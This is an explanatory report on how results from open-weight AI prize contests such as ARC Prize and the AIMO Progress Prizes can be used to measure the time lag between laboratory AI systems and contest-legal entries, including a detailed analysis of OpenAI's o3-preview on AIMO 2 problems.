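# What open-weight prize entries reveal about how fast frontier AI capability spreads

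## What is a contest-legal entry, and how does it differ from a laboratory's system?

A contest-legal entry is an AI system that meets the rules of a prize for systems anybody can download and run. Such prizes include the ARC Prize, which covers abstract visual puzzles, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Progress Prizes, which cover competition mathematics. Both run on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. To win, a team must submit a program that works without an internet connection, on hardware the organisers chose, within a time limit, and then publish it.

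A laboratory system is a model that a leading developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs and controls. Customers send it questions over the internet but never receive a copy of the model. Some laboratory systems are unreleased.

Nearly all prize winners build on models with downloadable weights, so the prizes might show how long a capability takes to spread from laboratories to small teams. If a contest winner reaches a score nine months after a laboratory's system did, the capability may have taken nine months to spread. Whether that inference holds depends a good deal on what the contests measure and under what conditions.

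### What the contests ask

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. Each task has its own rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) stress in *ARC Prize 2025* that solving a task takes no language or specialist knowledge, only concepts that small children have, such as objects and simple arithmetic.

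ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules harder, for instance by chaining several steps or giving a symbol a meaning within the task. People take an average of about 300 seconds per task, compared with about 30 for the older set, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions or stated goal, and must learn by playing what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win.

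The scoring differs too. On the grid puzzles, a solver has two attempts at each test grid, and one of them must match the right answer in every cell. On ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on how few moves the agent makes. If a typical successful human player needs *h* moves for a level and the agent takes *a*, the level earns about (*h*/*a*)², with a cap slightly above full marks. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human gets a quarter of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves are counted, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score. An agent that scores 50% may therefore have solved every game, with some 40% more moves than people used.

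AIMO problems are olympiad-style maths questions with whole-number answers, so that a computer can mark them without checking a proof. In one sample problem from *02 Data Understanding*, a contestant's notes on the first contest, the solver is given two equations that a function on the whole numbers must satisfy and has to find its value at 100. The answer is 199.

The problems have become harder with each AIMO contest. *The Progress Prize*, the official page of XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds AIMO, placed the first set at the level of intermediate high-school competitions, below the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The second set was at the level of national olympiads. The contestant's write-up *Solving International Mathematical Olympiad with GPT-OSS-120B (AIMO3)* describes the third set as IMO-style problems. A score of 30 out of 50 in one contest is therefore not equivalent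 to the same score in the next.

### The parts of an entry

A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download and run, but its training data and training code may not be public. AIMO's organisers made this distinction in June 2026, when they announced a separate contest for fully open models and admitted only three families: OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus (AIMO Prize, 2026).

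Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a narrower job. The team that won AIMO 2 fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Base, an open-weight model, on millions of synthetic solutions to mathematics problems. NVIDIA, which employed the team, says in *Math Test?*, its account of the win, that two larger open-weight models wrote most of those solutions. Training a smaller model on a stronger one's output is called distillation.

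Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and usually makes the model faster but can reduce its accuracy. Contestants use it to fit large models into the contest machine's memory. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, count 125 billion parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that several teams used in 2026. At sixteen bits each, those parameters take up 250 gigabytes, but the ARC-AGI-2 contest machine has four graphics processors with 24 gigabytes each, or 96 in total. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, got the same model to run there by deleting parts of it, storing much of the rest at three bits per weight, and using distillation to train the compressed version.

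A model can also use more computation while it answers, by writing out longer reasoning or trying a problem several times. In NVIDIA's example, a model answers a question up to twelve times, stops early if enough answers agree, and submits the most common one. Test-time training changes the model's weights before it answers, using the worked examples in each test task. Chollet and colleagues credit this method for the top scores in the ARC Prizes of 2024 and 2025.

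The harness is the software around the model that feeds it the task, keeps its notes, runs its tools and passes on its answers. It can greatly affect scores, judging by the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

### Why a laboratory's model cannot enter

ARC Prize's 2026 rules bar internet access while Kaggle evaluates an entry, which excludes any model that a team can reach only through a company's service. The publication rule would also exclude such a model, because entrants must release their own code under a public-domain type of licence, and everything they use from others must carry an open-source licence that permits public sharing. Banwait (2026) explains in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that ARC-AGI-3 teams include all the weights and software in the submission and can add nothing later.

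These rules restrict how entrants access a model, whichever company made it. The weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are free to download, and ARC Prize supplies a template for entering with that model, though *GPT OSS on Kaggle* warns that it runs slowly on the contest hardware. Entrants can also come from large companies. The seven people who won AIMO 2 worked for Nvidia, which makes the contest's chips. The compute cap, the limit on hardware and running time, applies only while Kaggle scores the entry, so a team may spend whatever it can afford on training beforehand.

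The table sets out the main limits. A dash marks a figure left open, not a contest without a limit.

| Contest | Hardware for scoring | Hours | Models | What winners publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO 1 (2024) | — | — | Parameters must be publishable | Code, method, data and model parameters |
| AIMO 2 (opened 2024) | Four NVIDIA L4s | 5 | Must run offline | The winning solution |
| AIMO 3 (opened 2025) | Room for roughly gpt-oss-120b, quantized | — | Must run offline | The winning solution |
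| ARC Prize 2024 | About half the compute of 2025 | — | Must run offline | The winning solution |
| ARC Prize 2025 | Four NVIDIA L4s | 12 | Must run offline; borrowed parts under a licence that allows sharing | All code and methods, before private scores arrive |
| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | Four NVIDIA L4s | 12 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 |
| ARC Prize 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | 9 | As in 2025 | As in 2025 |

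The AIMO 3 size limit is an estimate that Deleted User 968128 (2025) made early in the contest on a mathematicians' forum, in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*. The Konwinski Prize, a Kaggle contest in fixing bugs in real software, applied the same offline format to programming.

Some contests also set a release cutoff, a date after which newly published models no longer qualify. A cutoff adds its own delay, since an entry scored in June may rely on models from February, which are already four months old. ARC Prize's overview of its 2026 rules lists no such date.

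Under these caps, AIMO 2 entries had six minutes for each of 50 problems, and ARC-AGI-2 entries must cover 240 tasks in one twelve-hour run, or three minutes each. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open-weight model, produces about 490 tokens (fragments of words) per second on the four L4s, which Nguyen and Trinh calculate allows roughly 62,000 tokens for each test grid. That is enough for one long attempt at each grid but not for a second of the same length, although the rules allow two answers.

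### Hidden problems and two leaderboards

A Kaggle entry of this type is a notebook, a document of runnable code. According to ARC Prize, Kaggle first runs an ARC-AGI-3 notebook to check that it works and, once the team formally submits it, runs it again on games the team has never seen.

Kaggle has a public leaderboard, which shows scores while the contest is open, and a private leaderboard, which appears at the end and determines the prizes. The problems behind both are hidden, and "public" refers only to the scores. In AIMO 1, the private leaderboard determined the prizes for the top five teams, but to win the much larger remainder of the fund, a team needed 47 correct answers out of 50 on both leaderboards.

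Contests keep separate public and private scores because teams submit many times. Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions to the ARC Prize in 2025. When a team keeps the best of many results, that result is partly luck. Nguyen and Trinh repeatedly ran identical versions of one small model, and its scores had a standard deviation of almost two points. Until the private score is released, it is therefore best to assume the public one is slightly high, although NVIDIA's AIMO 2 entry did better on the final problems than on the public-leaderboard ones.

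ARC tasks come in three groups. Anyone can study and train on the public tasks. The semi-private tasks are hidden from contestants and used to rank teams during the contest, but ARC Prize also uses them to test outside companies' models. The private tasks decide the prizes, and very few people have access to them. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 55 in each of the two hidden groups. Since 2025, ARC Prize has required teams to publish their solutions before they learn their private scores, so that no team can see a winning score and then decide to keep its method secret.

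### How ARC Prize tests laboratory models

ARC Prize tests laboratory models differently from contest entries. It has to send the tasks to a company's servers, and although it requires the company to agree to retain no data, it concedes that some leakage is possible. It therefore tests these models only on the semi-private set, not on the private set that decides the prize. Laboratory systems and prize winners can be compared most closely on the semi-private set, where both receive scores.

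Laboratory systems are tested on much larger budgets than contest entries. A Kaggle run on ARC-AGI-2 uses about $50 of computing, or about 20 cents for each of its 240 tasks. ARC Prize's testing policy allows up to $10,000 for one run of a laboratory model, or about $83 for each of 120 semi-private tasks, which is roughly 400 times the contestants' allowance per task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, lists runs that cost well above that cap, at between about $17,000 and $48,000 for 55 games.

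The harnesses also differ, and here contest teams have some advantages. On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a laboratory model receives the task and returns a grid, by default without tools or the ability to run code. A contest team may use any software that fits on the machine. Frieder's entry, for example, has several agents write small programs, test them and revise the results.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation first planned to test laboratory models without a harness. It now reports results under two. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, so a laboratory score on ARC-AGI-3 means little unless the harness is named with it.

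Contest teams also have the advantage that they can spend months preparing solely for the ARC-AGI-3 games, whereas the foundation wants its official scores to come from general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for them. The compute cap lowers contest entries' scores, while tailored software, targeted training and repeated submissions raise them. The net effect isn't obvious in advance and may well differ between benchmarks.

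Scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games do not solve the problem, because anyone can study those games beforehand and the foundation has changed its account of how hard they are. In its April 2026 paper, the foundation described them as easier than the hidden games, but in its current policy it treats them as harder than the semi-private set.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best private score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in the results of 4 December 2026. One interpretation is that the winners were catching up with a level the laboratories had reached some time before. The general claim is that winning scores track frontier capability after a delay regular enough to measure.

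## How can a time lag be calculated from contest scores?

The calculation needs two curves on one chart, plotting score against date. One shows the best score any laboratory system has reached by each date, and the other shows the best score among contest-legal entries. Neither curve can fall, because each shows the best result so far.

The score gap is the vertical distance between the curves on a given date. The diffusion lag is the horizontal distance between them at a given score, *s*:

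L(s) = t_contest(s) − t_lab(s)

Here t_lab(s) is the date a laboratory system first reached score s, and t_contest(s) is the date a contest-legal entry first did. If a laboratory system first scored 40% in January and a contest entry first did so in October, the lag at 40% is nine months.

Economists have compared countries in this way. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years earlier the United States had last used a technology as heavily as another country did. Spain had about as many personal computers per head in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, so its lag was 13 years. Because the lags are in years, they can be compared across technologies as different as computers and tractors. Lags in months likewise allow comparisons between AIMO, which counts problems, and ARC-AGI, which gives percentages.

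*How far behind are open models?*, by the team behind the WeirdML programming benchmark, applied the method to AI models. On most benchmarks, it set a threshold every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, passed several thresholds. The open-weight DeepSeek R1 passed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months.

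### Why a growing gap need not mean a longer lag

In this invented example, contest entries always reach a score exactly 12 months after the laboratories.

| Month | Best laboratory score | Best contest-legal score | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | — | — |
| 6 | 15% | — | — |
| 12 | 25% | 10% | 15 |
| 18 | 45% | 15% | 30 |
| 24 | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 30 | 92% | 45% | 47 |
| 36 | 98% | 75% | 23 |
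| 42 | 99% | 92% | 7 |

The lag stays the same while the gap grows from 15 points to 50 and then falls to 7. A gap can even widen while the lag shrinks. If the contest entry had scored 30% instead of 25% at month 24, it would have been only 10.5 months behind, because the laboratories passed 30% at about month 13.5. The gap would still have been 45 points, three times as wide as a year earlier.

The gap in points equals the lag in months multiplied by the laboratories' average monthly gain over that lag. At month 24, the laboratories had gained 50 points in 12 months, or about four points a month. For a given lag, the gap widens when the laboratories speed up and closes as they approach 100%, because they have few points left to gain. Someone who saw only the last row of the table might think the contest teams had nearly caught up, although they were still a year behind. The winning score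 on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026 was 91.25%, so no laboratory can lead it by more than 8.75 points, however many months ahead it is.

An index without a fixed maximum avoids the problem at the top. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one such index. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points should correspond to about seven months. Measured directly, the average lag was four months, but this counts an open-weight model as level unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open-weight model's estimated score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

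### How capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of why both curves rise. Pilz, Heim and Brown define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for a given amount of money spent on computing for training. It improves as chips become cheaper and training methods get better. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

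When efficiency improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). Any given budget, including the largest, also buys better performance than before (the performance effect). In the paper's example, a big investor is the first to train a model with "Capability X", followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual. By then, the big investor has moved well beyond X. In a contest, the access effect lets small teams reach an old laboratory score, but the performance effect raises the leading laboratories' scores too, so a gap remains.

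The model yields a formula for the lag if we also assume that each year a dollar buys as much performance as *r* dollars did the year before. A small team that spends 1/*k* as much as a laboratory then reaches the laboratory's present level after ln *k* / ln *r* years. This holds at every level of performance, whatever the shape of the curve that relates spending to performance. On the ImageNet figures, the price fell about 200-fold in four years, so a team with 1/200 of the leader's budget would have been about four years behind.

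The basic model assumes that every developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from new methods, and that they can use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which lengthens the lag. Releasing a model's weights shortens the lag, because others no longer have to pay for the original training. Nearly all contest winners benefit from such releases, so their lag depends heavily on when someone releases a strong model, as well as on how fast training becomes cheaper.

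### What else enters the measured lag

The lag is longer because teams have to wait for good open weights. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set of 3.2 million written solutions, including 2.7 million produced by DeepSeek-R1. The AIMO 2 winners could not have built this set before R1 came out in January 2025. This wait is a real part of diffusion, since any small team would face it. Most of the other influences on the lag come from how contests and benchmarks operate.

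The compute cap also lengthens the lag. Moshkov and colleagues trained a model to choose the best of several candidate solutions, which worked better than taking the most common answer, but the contest's time limit kept it out of their entry. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year, which gives a rough way to convert such limits into time. If a contest allows a tenth of the computing that a laboratory used, the formula above gives a delay of 12 to 17 months.

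The formula gives a lag of 2.6 to 3.7 years for the roughly 400-fold difference in budget per task on ARC-AGI-2. This is too long, because the benchmark appeared only in March 2025 and a contest entry had passed 90% by December 2026. Laboratories may not need their whole budget, and contest teams can partly make up for a smaller one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports a shorter delay, with frontier performance reaching consumer hardware within a year.

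A compute cap lowers the contest curve rather than delaying it, because a team under a cap has the model but cannot use it fully. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a study of 25 technologies in 139 countries, draws the same distinction, treating a horizontal shift in a country's adoption curve as late arrival and a vertical shift as less intensive use. A lowered curve still reaches every score later, so the cap adds to the calculated lag. Running the same entry with and without the cap could separate the two effects.

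Specialization shortens the calculated lag, because an entry built for one kind of puzzle reaches a given score sooner than a general-purpose model of similar ability. Repeated submissions also shorten it, at least on the public leaderboard, because the first system to pass a threshold has often had an unusually good run. Outside contests, benchmarks usually include more closed models than open ones, which lengthens the lag.

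The lag looks longer if the contest's private tasks are harder than the semi-private tasks that laboratory models receive, and shorter if they are easier. *How far behind are open models?* points out that any leak of the semi-private tasks to the companies would also lengthen the measured lag, by raising laboratory scores and making their crossing dates earlier.

The calculated lag also depends on the harnesses, because it gets shorter if the contest entry has a better one and longer if the laboratory model does. On ARC-AGI-3, whether GPT-6 Astra had passed 90% depends on the harness used.

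Even the laboratory's date can be ambiguous. Epoch AI lists 20 December 2024 as the publication date of OpenAI's o3 and 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version it tested. Using the later date would shorten any lag measured from o3 by almost four months. The measured lag is also too short if a laboratory reached the score earlier with a model it kept secret.

### What deadlines and opening dates hide

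Suppose the invented contest takes place only at months 12, 24 and 36, with winning scores of 10%, 25% and 75%. Teams could have reached 45% by month 30, but the result appears only at month 36, so the measured lag at 45% is 18 months instead of the true 12. At 30%, the measured lag is 22.5 months. With yearly deadlines, we know only that teams became able to reach a score sometime between two contests, and using the later date overstates the lag.

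ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem, since the best private score jumped from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. For any score in between, the final results leave about a year of uncertainty over when it was first reached. Comin and colleagues fill gaps in their historical data by drawing a straight line between neighbouring observations. Doing the same here would put the 50% score between four and five months after the 2025 result. I would not rely much on that date, because contest scores can jump when a new model comes out. The public leaderboard gives more precise dates, but its scores come from different tasks and are more subject to luck.

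A large jump also produces a different lag at each score it passes. At month 36 in the example, the lag is 12 months at 75% but 22.5 months at 30%. The lag at the entry's own score better measures how far behind that entry is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses this approach, comparing each open-weight model with the earliest proprietary model to reach the same level.

If a contest opens after laboratories have passed a score, its leaderboard gives only the latest possible date at which small teams first became able to reach it. On 1 December 2025, early in AIMO 3, Deleted User 968128 reported that the leaderboard already showed a score of 38 out of 50. Gpt-oss-120b, about the largest model the contest allowed, had been available since August, so a team could perhaps have reached that score months earlier if the contest had been open.

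Each AIMO contest is also harder than the last, so the results don't form a single curve. To calculate a lag, someone has to test an AI lab's model on the same problems, as happened once with OpenAI's o3-preview.

Contest entries have not yet reached some scores. If a laboratory reached 95% eight months ago and no contest entry has done so, the lag at 95% is at least eight months, but its full length is unknown. Leaving out such cases can make recent lags look too short, because only the fastest followers have caught up. The WeirdML team deals with this by assigning each lag to the date when the open-weight model caught up. Its figures therefore measure how old a score was when an open-weight model matched it, and don't predict how long open-weight models will need to match today's best closed model.

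### How much 50 problems can settle

The AIMO 2 winners solved 34 of the 50 private problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends treating test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. If a system solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 34 out of 50, it is 0.066, or 3.3 problems. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 27.5 to 40.5 problems.

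Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations in *Position* and found that such intervals tend to be too narrow on small tests. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is about 27 to 40 for a score of 34 out of 50. The choice matters more near the top of the scale, because the usual formula gives no margin of error for a perfect 50, while the Wilson interval is about 46 to 50.

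A three-problem difference is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another. If one system solves 34 of 50 problems and another solves 37 of a different 50, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 problems. If both attempt the same problems, the error is usually smaller, because they tend to fail on the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it falls to 3.2 problems, which is still more than the difference. Even if the higher-scoring system solved every problem the other did and three more, the evidence would be weak, because if two equally good systems differed on three problems, all three would favor the same system a quarter of the time.

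An error in score can be converted into an error in time by dividing it by the rate of progress. An error of 3.3 problems corresponds to just under two months if laboratories gain two problems a month, and to more than six months if they gain half a problem a month. The 4.5-problem figure applies to a lag based on two separate sets, because the laboratory and contest scores both contain errors. It corresponds to about two months at the faster rate and nine at the slower.

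Larger collections of benchmarks don't remove the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates a score of 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. At 14 points a year, this interval spans about nine months, although comparing two models on the same resampled data can reduce the uncertainty about their difference. Converting scores to time becomes almost useless near a benchmark's maximum. Between months 36 and 42 of the invented example, laboratories gain only one percentage point, and at that rate one problem out of 50 is equivalent to a year.

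### Is a contest score a "lagging indicator"?

Contest scores are only loosely a lagging indicator of frontier capability. Economists call unemployment a lagging indicator because it often keeps rising after a recession ends. Contest scores would be a lagging indicator if they followed laboratory scores after a fairly steady delay, but they directly measure how well small teams can use released models on limited hardware.

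The lag may vary over time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months on one general index. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, also objects that a single "distance" hides which capabilities the models have. Open models that are close behind on grid puzzles may be further behind in mathematics.

Contest scores can also rise without any change at the frontier. ARC Prize roughly doubled its computing allowance between 2024 and 2025, which could have improved scores even with the same models. If companies stopped releasing the weights of strong models, contest scores might stall while laboratories' models kept improving.

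A contest entry could reach a score before any laboratory system, which would make the lag negative. Comin and colleagues had a similar problem with mobile phones. By 2002, some countries used them more heavily than the United States, the supposed leader, so there was no earlier American date for comparison.

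## What happened when OpenAI's o3-preview was given the AIMO winners' problems?

OpenAI's o3-preview solved many more of the problems than the best contest entries did, and much faster hardware closed only a small part of the gap. In March 2025, o3-preview, an early version of o3 that OpenAI never released, attempted 50 AIMO 2 problems that the contest teams had also faced. It solved 43 at its lowest computing setting, 46 at the medium setting and 47 at the highest. On Kaggle's machine, NemoSkills, the Nvidia team that won the contest, solved 33 of the same problems, and the runner-up, imagination-research, solved 34. AIMO published the comparison on 5 September 2025, under the title *The gap between commercial and open-source LLMs for Olympiad-level math is shrinking*.

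Because both sides had the same problems, none of the gap comes from one set being harder than the other.

### How the comparison worked

AIMO released ten of AIMO 2's 110 problems as examples and divided the rest equally between the public and private leaderboards. o3-preview received the 50 used for the public leaderboard. According to Moshkov and colleagues, the contest problems had never appeared online, so nobody could have trained a model on them. The teams never saw them because Kaggle fed them to each notebook one at a time and returned only a total score.

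o3-preview ran only on OpenAI's terms, so the problems had to go to the model. The 50 private problems stayed out of the experiment, which was sensible, since the contest was still in its last weeks.

Repeated submissions may have raised the teams' public scores a little. Teams could submit once a day, and NVIDIA says its team submitted every evening and revised the model the next day. One participant in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, a forum discussion Rute began in 2024, reported that a notebook that scored 10 could get 13 to 15 when resubmitted. Resubmitting gave no such help on the private problems, where NemoSkills solved one more than on the public ones. *Deepseek-14b-sft-dpo4* (You, Ning and Lin, 2025), which describes imagination-research's model, reports a score of 34 on the public problems and only 29 on the private ones.

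The scores in the table come from several ways of counting.

| System | Conditions | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, low compute | Single attempt | 43 |
| o3-preview, medium compute | Single attempt | 46 |
| o3-preview, high compute | Sample-and-rank, top answer only | 47 |
| o3-preview, high compute | Sample-and-rank, top two answers | 50 |
| NemoSkills | Kaggle's limits | 33 |
| NemoSkills | Eight H100s, no time limit | 35 |
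| imagination-research | Kaggle's limits | 34 |
| imagination-research | Eight H100s, no time limit | 35 |
| Top five teams, pooled | Solved by at least one of the five | 38 |
| All teams, pooled | Solved by at least one team | 47 |

In a single attempt, the model works through the problem once and gives one answer. With sample-and-rank, it writes many solutions, ranks their answers, and submits the top one. On three problems, o3-preview ranked the correct answer second, and counting those answers raises its score from 47 to 50. AIMO 2 accepted only one answer per problem, so 47 is the right score to compare with a contest entry's. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, a paper on the third AIMO contest, instead compares 50 for commercial models with 34 for the best Kaggle entry. That comparison uses the most generous count for o3-preview and the most restricted conditions for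 the teams.

The pooled scores count a problem as solved if any team in the group got it right. Nobody could have entered a system that scored this well, because nobody knew during the contest which team's answer to trust. Chance also inflates the score for all teams. Answers run from 0 to 999, and more than 2,000 teams took part. If 2,000 entries each guessed at random, at least one would get a given problem right about 86% of the time. Real wrong answers aren't random guesses, but the all-team score of 47 is still poor evidence of what open-weight models could solve. The five-team score of 38 is more informative, because this kind of luck hardly matters with so few teams.

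### How much of the gap came from the compute cap?

The two leading entries, NemoSkills and imagination-research, also ran without time limits on eight H100s, data-centre processors far more powerful than Kaggle's four L4s. Both solved 35 of the 50 problems, a gain of two for NemoSkills and one for imagination-research. That left them eight behind o3-preview at low compute and twelve behind it at high compute. (AIMO says o3-preview led NemoSkills by seven at the low setting, but the scores it reports, 43 and 35, differ by eight.) A lead of eight on the same 50 problems is more than twice the likely sampling error, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

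The simplest interpretation is that Kaggle's compute cap explains one or two problems of the gap between the teams and o3-preview, and that o3-preview being a better model explains the other eight or more.

That interpretation understates how much the cap limited the teams. They had chosen their models, both with about 14 billion parameters, to fit Kaggle's machine, and the rerun used the same models. A team that had expected eight H100s and unlimited time from the start would probably have built a larger model.

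Moshkov and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how much this matters. They tested their models on 256 problems from American school and university-run contests. When their results for the separate contests are combined, the model they entered on Kaggle solved about 68% by majority vote over 64 attempts. Their strongest later system solved about 77%. It had 32 billion parameters and used the solution-picking method that the time limit had kept out of the contest. On a set of 50 problems, that difference would be about four problems.

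The cap does not explain all four, however. A better-trained version of the 14-billion-parameter model, still using a majority vote, reached about 73%, and the cap did not prevent that training. The larger model and the selection method added about three more percentage points, or one or two problems out of 50. Adding these to the one or two recovered by using H100s suggests that the cap lowered NemoSkills' score by perhaps three or four problems in all.

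A much larger model would not necessarily have done better. DeepSeek-R1, which was far too big for Kaggle's machine, beat the Kaggle model when each had a single attempt at a problem. But with a majority vote over 64 attempts, it solved about 64% of the 256 problems, compared with 68% for the Kaggle model. Unlike DeepSeek-R1, the Kaggle model could run code as it worked. To get the full benefit of eight H100s, a team would have had to train a large model specially for the contest, and the rerun doesn't show how well that would have worked.

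These estimates also assume that gains on practice problems carry over to the contest, which was not always true for NemoSkills. Near the end, the team had a model that did much better in its own tests, but they could not get a high score with it on Kaggle. Moshkov and colleagues suggest several reasons, including noisy scores and the model's answers being about 10% longer, which used up time needed for harder problems.

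Much more hardware helped NemoSkills' entry only a little because the entry chose its answers by vote. It normally had 350 seconds per problem and could use up to 210 more saved on earlier ones. Without a limit, it could finish longer solutions and collect more votes, but voting fails whenever a wrong answer is the most common one. In one of the team's tests, the entered model found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 81.3% of problems, but the right answer won the vote on only 69.1%. The gap is equivalent to about six problems out of 50, and more votes of the same kind would recover few of them.

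Compression may have held back imagination-research too. Its contest entry stored each weight in four bits, and the team may have kept those weights for the H100 run. When Moshkov and colleagues compressed their own model from sixteen bits per weight to four, it ran about twice as fast, but its accuracy fell by ten percentage points on one set of problems and six on another.

OpenAI did not disclose what hardware o3-preview used, so the H100 run gave the teams more computing power but could not match o3-preview's. A difference in compute could still explain some of the remaining eight-problem gap. o3-preview's results are slight evidence against this, because it solved only four more problems at high compute than at low. But that evidence is hard to rely on without knowing how much compute the low setting used.

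### Were the systems level once cost is taken into account?

The scores support AIMO's conclusion that o3-preview had a clear lead in absolute terms. AIMO's other conclusion, that the open models and o3-preview were roughly level after adjusting for cost, is much harder to accept.

The cost argument relies on the top five teams' pooled score of 38, which is five below o3-preview's 43 at low compute. The pooled score counts a problem as solved if any of the five entries got it right, so a real system could match it only by picking out the correct answer every time, at no extra cost. The best single entry scored 35, even on H100s. If the teams get credit for any correct answer among five, o3-preview should get similar credit, and it needed only two answers per problem to reach 50 at high compute. A fairer test would have combined the five entries by a vote and scored the result.

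Pooling also multiplies the cost. ARC Prize puts twelve hours on Kaggle's four L4s at about $50. At that rate, a five-hour AIMO run costs about $21, or 42 cents a problem, and five runs cost about $2.10 a problem. In its comparison, AIMO cites costs below $1.

o3-preview's cost is far less certain, since OpenAI never sold the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, its report on the same model's grid-puzzle results from December 2024, gives $27 per task in low-compute mode. A maths problem may need more or less reasoning than a grid puzzle, and "low compute" may not have meant the same thing in both tests. The estimates themselves were also unstable. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, a reprinted TechCrunch story, reports that ARC Prize later thought o3 might have cost as much as $30,000 per task. With no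 official price, it had used the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, as a stand-in.

Neither end of this price range implies parity. If o3-preview cost $27 a problem, a single contest entry was about 65 times cheaper, and AIMO's conclusion understates the open models' cost advantage. If it cost less than a dollar, o3-preview solved ten more problems than NemoSkills' Kaggle entry for a broadly similar price. AIMO could reasonably have said that the contest entries were cheap for what they achieved. To claim rough parity, it would need a known price for o3-preview and a single open system to compare it with.

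The experiment can't establish the title's claim that the gap "is shrinking", because a test on one date can show how large a gap is but not whether it is getting smaller. Simon Frieder, one of AIMO's organisers, made a similar claim in a 2025 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The talk's abstract, *AIMO Remarks*, describes open-source models as "rapidly closing the gap" on tasks where researchers agree on the right benchmark. Nitarach reports that the open-weight gpt-oss-120b later averaged 39.3 out of 50 in AIMO 3, and argues that this narrows the gap. The score is good evidence that contest entries improved, especially as the problems were harder, although the hardware was better too. But the o3-preview scores used for comparison were about a year old, and the laboratories had improved their own models since then.

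### Which date should a lag start from?

March 2025 is the best-supported date to use for OpenAI when calculating a diffusion lag. An OpenAI system could solve 43 to 47 of these problems by then, and may have been able to earlier, since ARC Prize had tested a model of the same name in December 2024.

OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025, but that date can't be used as the release date for o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, and that customers could not get as much computing per question as o3-preview had used. On ARC-AGI-1, the released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, while o3-preview scored 76% at low compute and 88% at high. The released o3 may not have matched o3-preview on the AIMO problems either.

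The publication date is even worse. Using September instead of March shortens any lag by five to six months, only because AIMO announced the result late. Because of the delay, the best public score on these 50 problems from March until September was in the mid-thirties, although OpenAI's model had already scored 47. Any estimate of the laboratories' capability based on public scores would therefore have been too low.

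No entry had reached 43 on these problems when AIMO 2 closed, so the experiment doesn't show how long the lag at that score lasted. To measure it, someone would have to test later entries on the same 50 problems under the contest's rules.

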